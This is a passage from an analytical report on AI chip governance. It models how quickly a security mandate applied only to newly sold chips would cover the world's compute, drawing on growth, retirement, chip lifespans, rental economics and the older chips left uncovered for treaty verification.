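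The January table itself is flawed because its rows have **different end dates**. Nvidia's rows stop on 26 October 2025, Google's on 2 November and AMD's in September, while Amazon's and Huawei's continue to the end of December. Epoch AI's later spending data show about $15.5 billion of GB200 sales and $32.0 billion of GB300 sales for the whole fourth quarter. At the January table's prices, that is about 1.16 million Blackwell chips, compared with 277,000 in the table's partial quarter. Adding the missing chips brings Blackwell to about 8.7 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, or 43%.

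## How fast the uncovered share shrinks as new chips arrive

Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips in late 2024, and by late October 2025 they made up about 35% of the H100e in Epoch AI's January 2026 sales table. Owners had retired very few older chips by then, so the older chips' share fell because the total grew. Growth this fast would also raise the coverage of any mandate that applies only to new chips.

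### The turnover formula

Suppose a mandate covers a share *p* of new chips from its start date, and no older ones. If the stock at the start is *S* and grows by a factor *g* a year with no retirements, then after *t* years it is *Sg*ᵗ. All of that except the original *S* is new, so the coverage figure is:

$$C(t) = \frac{p\,(S g^t - S)}{S g^t} = p\,(1 - g^{-t})$$

With *p* at 1 and *g* at 2.6, coverage is 62% after one year, 85% after two and 94% after three. With *g* at 1.8, coverage is 44%, 69% and 83%. The old chips' share halves every nine months at the faster growth rate and every 14 months at the slower one.

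Coverage can never exceed *p*. An export mandate that reaches at most 28% of new compute would cover at most 26% of the stock after three years of 2.6-fold growth, and waiting longer would add almost nothing. (If software could also bring in some old chips on the first day, their share of the starting stock, multiplied by *g*⁻ᵗ, would be added to *C*.)

Coverage starts to grow only when the first covered chip ships, which may be long after a law passes. The amendment text for the Chip Security Act allows a year. On the earlier projection, the world's stock will be about 53 million H100e at the end of 2026, 137 million a year later and, if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, about 345 million at the end of 2028. A mandate on every new chip from January 2027 would then cover 85% of the stock by the end of 2028. A mandate from January 2028 would cover 60%, leaving 137 million H100e of older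 chips uncovered instead of 53 million. Buyers who know the date may also order early, as Chinese companies did with HBM before US controls took effect.

### Retirement and slower growth

If every chip leaves service at age *L* and the stock has been growing steadily, the chips in use are those sold in the last *L* years. The covered ones are a share *p* of those sold in the last *t* years, so, while *t* is no more than *L*:

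$$C(t) = p \cdot \frac{1 - g^{-t}}{1 - g^{-L}}$$

Each cell below gives coverage after one, two and three years, with *p* at 1:

| Yearly growth in the stock | No retirements | Retirement at six years | Retirement at four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 62%, 85%, 94% | 62%, 85%, 95% | 63%, 87%, 96% |
| 1.8-fold | 44%, 69%, 83% | 46%, 71%, 85% | 49%, 76%, 92% |
| 1.5-fold | 33%, 56%, 70% | 37%, 61%, 77% | 42%, 69%, 88% |
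| None | 0%, 0%, 0% | 17%, 33%, 50% | 25%, 50%, 75% |

Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, gets matching results for the age of a fleet. At 50% annual growth, 61% of the installed cards are no more than two years old, compared with 33% at zero growth.

At today's growth rates, an analyst can nearly ignore chip retirement when calculating the share. Epoch AI leaves it out of its sales totals, reasoning that compute grows far faster than it wears out. Retirement matters once growth slows, and in the bottom row of the table it is the only thing that raises coverage.

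The stock's growth rate would fall quickly if annual sales levelled off. Suppose buyers add 33 million H100e, the amount projected for 2026, in each of the next three years. A mandate on all these new chips would cover 38% of the stock after one year, 55% after two and 65% after three. A promise to legislators of 94% coverage therefore depends on the chip boom continuing.

### What a mandate in January 2025 would have covered

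Epoch AI's January 2026 table lets us work out what some mandates would have covered by the end of 2025. The memory column uses the same assumptions as the worked inventory.

| Hypothetical mandate | Number of chips | HBM capacity | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every new chip from January 2025 | 44% | 57% | 62% |
| Every new Nvidia chip from January 2025 | 17% | 34% | 37% |
| Every new chip from July 2025 | 20% | 28% | 30% |

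The first row is calculated from chips sold in 2025, which made up 9.04 million of the 20.68 million chips and 11.20 million of the 18.08 million H100e. The number of chips grew about 1.8-fold during the year and their total computing speed grew 2.6-fold, so the growth rates used above both describe 2025. Chips sold that year averaged 1.24 H100e each, compared with 0.59 for older chips.

Anyone inspecting the rest would still have had to check 11.6 million chips, more than half the total. The better estimate of how much computing had come under the rule would have been 62%, which is probably low because the table lacks Nvidia's last two months of sales. Epoch AI's later estimates for the whole year (13.3 million H100e added, 20 million in total) give 67%.

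In the Nvidia row, *p* depends on the unit. Nvidia sold about 40% of the year's new chips but 60% of the new H100e, so anyone using the formula has to calculate *p* and *g* in the same unit. The last row shows that a six-month delay would have halved year-end coverage, measured by computing speed.

These calculations use growth that had already happened, and a forecast would have been less accurate. In January 2025, an analyst who expected the stock to grow about 3.7-fold, as it had in 2024, would have predicted 73% coverage, measured by computing speed.

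### Turnover between chip generations

An earlier Epoch AI study covered only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. It used a dataset of large AI clusters to estimate which GPUs customers were installing, scaled the numbers up to match Nvidia's revenue, and subtracted chips that had probably failed. It found that a generation fell below half of Nvidia's cumulative compute about four years after it was introduced. Volta, introduced in 2017, fell below half in the third quarter of 2021. Ampere, the A100's generation, was introduced in 2020 and had fallen to 47% by the first quarter of 2024.

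Hopper's share fell faster. According to the January table, Nvidia first shipped Hopper in the third quarter of 2022, and Hopper's share dropped from 54% to 43% during the third quarter of 2025, about three years later.

For a security feature that arrives with a new chip generation, the time that generation takes to reach half of Nvidia's total compute matters more. Ampere and Hopper each took about five quarters from their first appearance in Epoch AI's older data. Blackwell took about three, but its figure is based on sales, while the other two are based mostly on chips in operation. These figures count only Nvidia chips, so a feature found only in Nvidia's newest generation takes longer to reach half of the world's compute.

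### Why old chips matter less

Old chips also become less useful, for several reasons that a share of H100e doesn't fully capture.

**Power** is the most important commercially. By the ratings in Epoch AI's table, an A100 needs about 1,270 watts per H100e, an H100 700 and a B200 475. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that in a data centre short of power, a large enough efficiency gap makes the older chip uneconomic to run, regardless of its book value.

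Current rents partly support this. Zeoli puts the rent of an A100 at $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and the cash cost of running it at about $0.40, so it still rents for roughly three times what it costs to run. But three A100s have the same rated power as one B200, which rented for $6.75 an hour in September 2026, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). An owner who could not get more power would earn $2.00 to $3.70 more an hour by replacing three A100s with one B200. At that rate a $37,000 B200 would pay for itself in one to two years, not counting its server and networking. Where power is limited, then, old chips stay in use largely because new ones are hard to get.

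**Memory** limits which models an old chip can serve. In the earlier example of a model with 480 GB of weights split across eight chips, each chip has to read 60 GB per token. An A100 reads about 2 TB/s, which is 40 GB per token at 50 tokens a second, so eight A100s can't run the model at that speed. At 25 tokens a second, each A100 could serve about four agents.

The H100e figure can overstate the A100's value to a developer who trains in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. The A100's 8-bit mode handles only integers, so the developer would have to run it at 16 bits, where it is worth 0.16 H100e instead of 0.32. However, Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026) quotes the head of Amazon's cloud business as saying that some customers with scientific workloads can't move to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips because they aren't precise enough.

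Hardware failures remove few chips from use. At one American research cluster, staff replaced only six cards while running 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. The annual replacement rates were 0.36% for A100s and 0.82% for H100s, but the H100 rate is based on about two replacements, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. Zeoli points out that the 9% annual failure rate often cited from Meta's Llama 3 training run counts interruptions, and most GPU memory errors clear after a restart.

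Old chips also stop being used for the largest training runs. The median of 3.9 years mentioned earlier comes from five designs, Nvidia's V100 and later, which were used for such runs for between 2.3 and 4.5 years. Epoch AI counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when published, and counted a chip as no longer in frontier use once seven months had passed without a new frontier model trained on it. By that test, the A100 and Google's TPU v4 are no longer in frontier use.

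### How long they stay in use

A chip that no longer trains frontier models can still be useful for many years. According to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*, the investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that AI chips would be obsolete in two or three years, while large cloud companies spread the chips' cost over five or six. Amazon has cut its estimate of the useful life of some AI hardware from six years to five, citing faster technological change.

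So far the evidence favours longer chip lifetimes. Zeoli reports that cloud companies retired Nvidia's K80 after about seven years, the V100 after eight and the P100 after nine, never because the chips had stopped working. Goedecke notes Google's claim that it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation. Software support may limit lifetimes more than hardware failure does, since Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from its main programming platform in 2025, also after eight years.

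The A100, now six years old, remains in demand. Amazon's cloud chief said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server except after a failure. In May, NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) reported that A100 cloud prices had risen nearly 15% since the start of the year. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reported in August that CoreWeave had signed an A100 contract running into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch.

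Nvidia and the cloud companies benefit when investors believe that chips last, so signed rental contracts are better evidence than the companies' general statements. But rental prices reflect the current shortage as well as the chips' usefulness. The price of one-year H100 contracts fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025 before recovering to $2.35 by March, and a glut of new chips could push it down again.

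Epoch AI's generation study assumed an average chip life of five years, a compromise between estimates of three and nine. Six years or more now looks like a better assumption for the next few years, which puts most coverage estimates close to the "no retirements" column.

A chip that a cloud company gets rid of may still be used elsewhere, because its next owner may have cheaper electricity or may not care about profit. About 317,000 A100s, a third of the A100s and A800s in the January table, have the same combined peak speed as 100,000 H100s. Running them for 100 days would cost about $300 million at Zeoli's running cost. In that time, at 20% of their 8-bit peak, they would do 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations, two thirds of the number used to train Grok 4. A government could afford this even though it would be a poor investment for a company. A treaty verifier should therefore subtract an old chip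 from the uncovered remainder only when there is evidence that it was destroyed.

### When the share falls and the amount doesn't

A mandate on new chips would not cover those already sold. If it started in January 2027 and reached every new chip, the 53 million H100e sold by then would make up 6% of the stock after three years of 2.6-fold annual growth. All 53 million would still be uncovered, less any that owners had retired.

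With *p* below 1, the uncovered amount grows. Ignoring retirements, it is:

$$U(t) = S\,\left[1 + (1-p)(g^t - 1)\right]$$

If the mandate reached 90% of new chips, coverage would rise to 85% in three years, but the uncovered amount would also grow, from 53 million to about 141 million H100e.

Retirements can reverse this only if they exceed the new uncovered supply. Let *d* be the share of the starting stock that owners retire in the first year, all of it uncovered. For the uncovered amount to fall that year, *p* has to satisfy:

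$$(1-p)(g - 1 + d) < d$$

If the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year and each chip lasts six years, only about 0.5% of the chips retire in the next year, because so few are old. To keep the uncovered amount from rising, the mandate would have to cover more than 99.7% of new compute. No realistic mandate does that, so the uncovered amount will almost certainly rise as long as sales keep growing at close to the present rate.

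Huawei's chips are a current example of how the uncovered amount can grow while its share shrinks. A mechanism on every chip except Huawei's would have left about 0.7 million H100e uncovered at the end of 2025, or 3.6% of the 20 million sold worldwide. If Huawei makes the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects in 2026, the uncovered amount will more than double to 1.6 million, but that will be only 3.0% of a 53-million total.

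### Better software on the same chips

Developers keep getting more out of each chip. On its earnings call, NVIDIA credited improvements across its hardware and software with a 2.7-fold increase in GB300 throughput in six months. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Part of that fall comes from cheaper computing, so the gain from algorithms is smaller.

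If *a* is the yearly factor by which software raises the useful work per H100e, the uncovered chips' usable capability is:

$$E(t) = U(t) \cdot a^t$$

Like utilisation, *a* cancels out of the coverage figure if it is the same for covered and uncovered chips. The uncovered share halves in a hypothetical year when owners retire 0.4 million H100e of uncovered chips, makers sell 16.4 million H100e, of which 1.6 million are uncovered, and software doubles the work each chip does.

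| | Start | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Total stock (H100e) | 10 million | 26 million |
| Uncovered (H100e) | 4 million | 5.2 million |
| Uncovered share | 40% | 20% |
| Work per H100e | 1 | 2 |
| Usable uncovered capability | 4 million | 10.4 million |

Usable capability rises 2.6-fold. It would have risen by 80% even without new uncovered chips, because 3.6 million H100e doing twice the work are equivalent to 7.2 million.

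Doubling may overstate the improvement for old chips. Engineers tune their programs mainly for the newest hardware, and some improvements need number formats or memory that an A100 lacks. By contrast, a model that reaches the same ability with fewer parameters helps every chip that can hold it. An analyst should therefore estimate *a* on the chips in the uncovered remainder rather than use Nvidia's figure for the GB300.

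### Choosing between a share and a fixed need

The uncovered share is the number of uncovered chips as a fraction of the current stock. Uncovered chips can also be compared with the number needed for a specific task, such as a particular training run. For example, matching Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 146,000 H100s running at 20% of their 8-bit peak.

The next table applies several yardsticks to the mandate that starts in January 2027, covers every new chip and leaves 53 million H100e of older chips in service. The fourth column assumes that the compute needed to match Grok 4's ability halves each year. The last column assumes that the largest training runs have grown fivefold a year since Grok 4 and will continue to do so.

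| Years after start | Uncovered share | Runs of Grok 4's size at once | Runs reaching Grok 4's ability at once | Runs of the current frontier size at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 360 | 360 | 37 |
| 1 | 38% | 360 | 730 | 7 |
| 2 | 15% | 360 | 1,450 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6% | 360 | 2,900 | 0.3 |

These figures are upper limits, because nobody could gather all the old chips for the purpose. The figures in the columns move in different directions, and each column is suited to a different concern.

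The share and the last column suit questions about relative power. If a treaty's members want to know whether a cheat could overtake them, they need to compare the hidden chips with everyone else's. Old chips fall behind quickly. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100e, as the world's largest AI data centre in September 2024. By June 2025 the record was 300,000 H100e.

For a danger with a fixed threshold, the middle columns are the right ones. Suppose a certain level of ability would let a model help someone design a biological weapon. The 53 million uncovered H100e can train such a model as easily in 2030 as in 2027, or more easily with better methods, and it makes no difference how many covered chips exist elsewhere. The same is true of a stolen model, which needs a fixed number of chips to run. (Covered chips might help with defences, in which case the share becomes relevant again.)

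Any fixed figure for the computing required also has to be updated as methods improve. If the requirement halves each year, a verifier who starts by looking for hidden groups of 146,000 H100e should look for groups of 73,000 after one year and about 18,000 after three.
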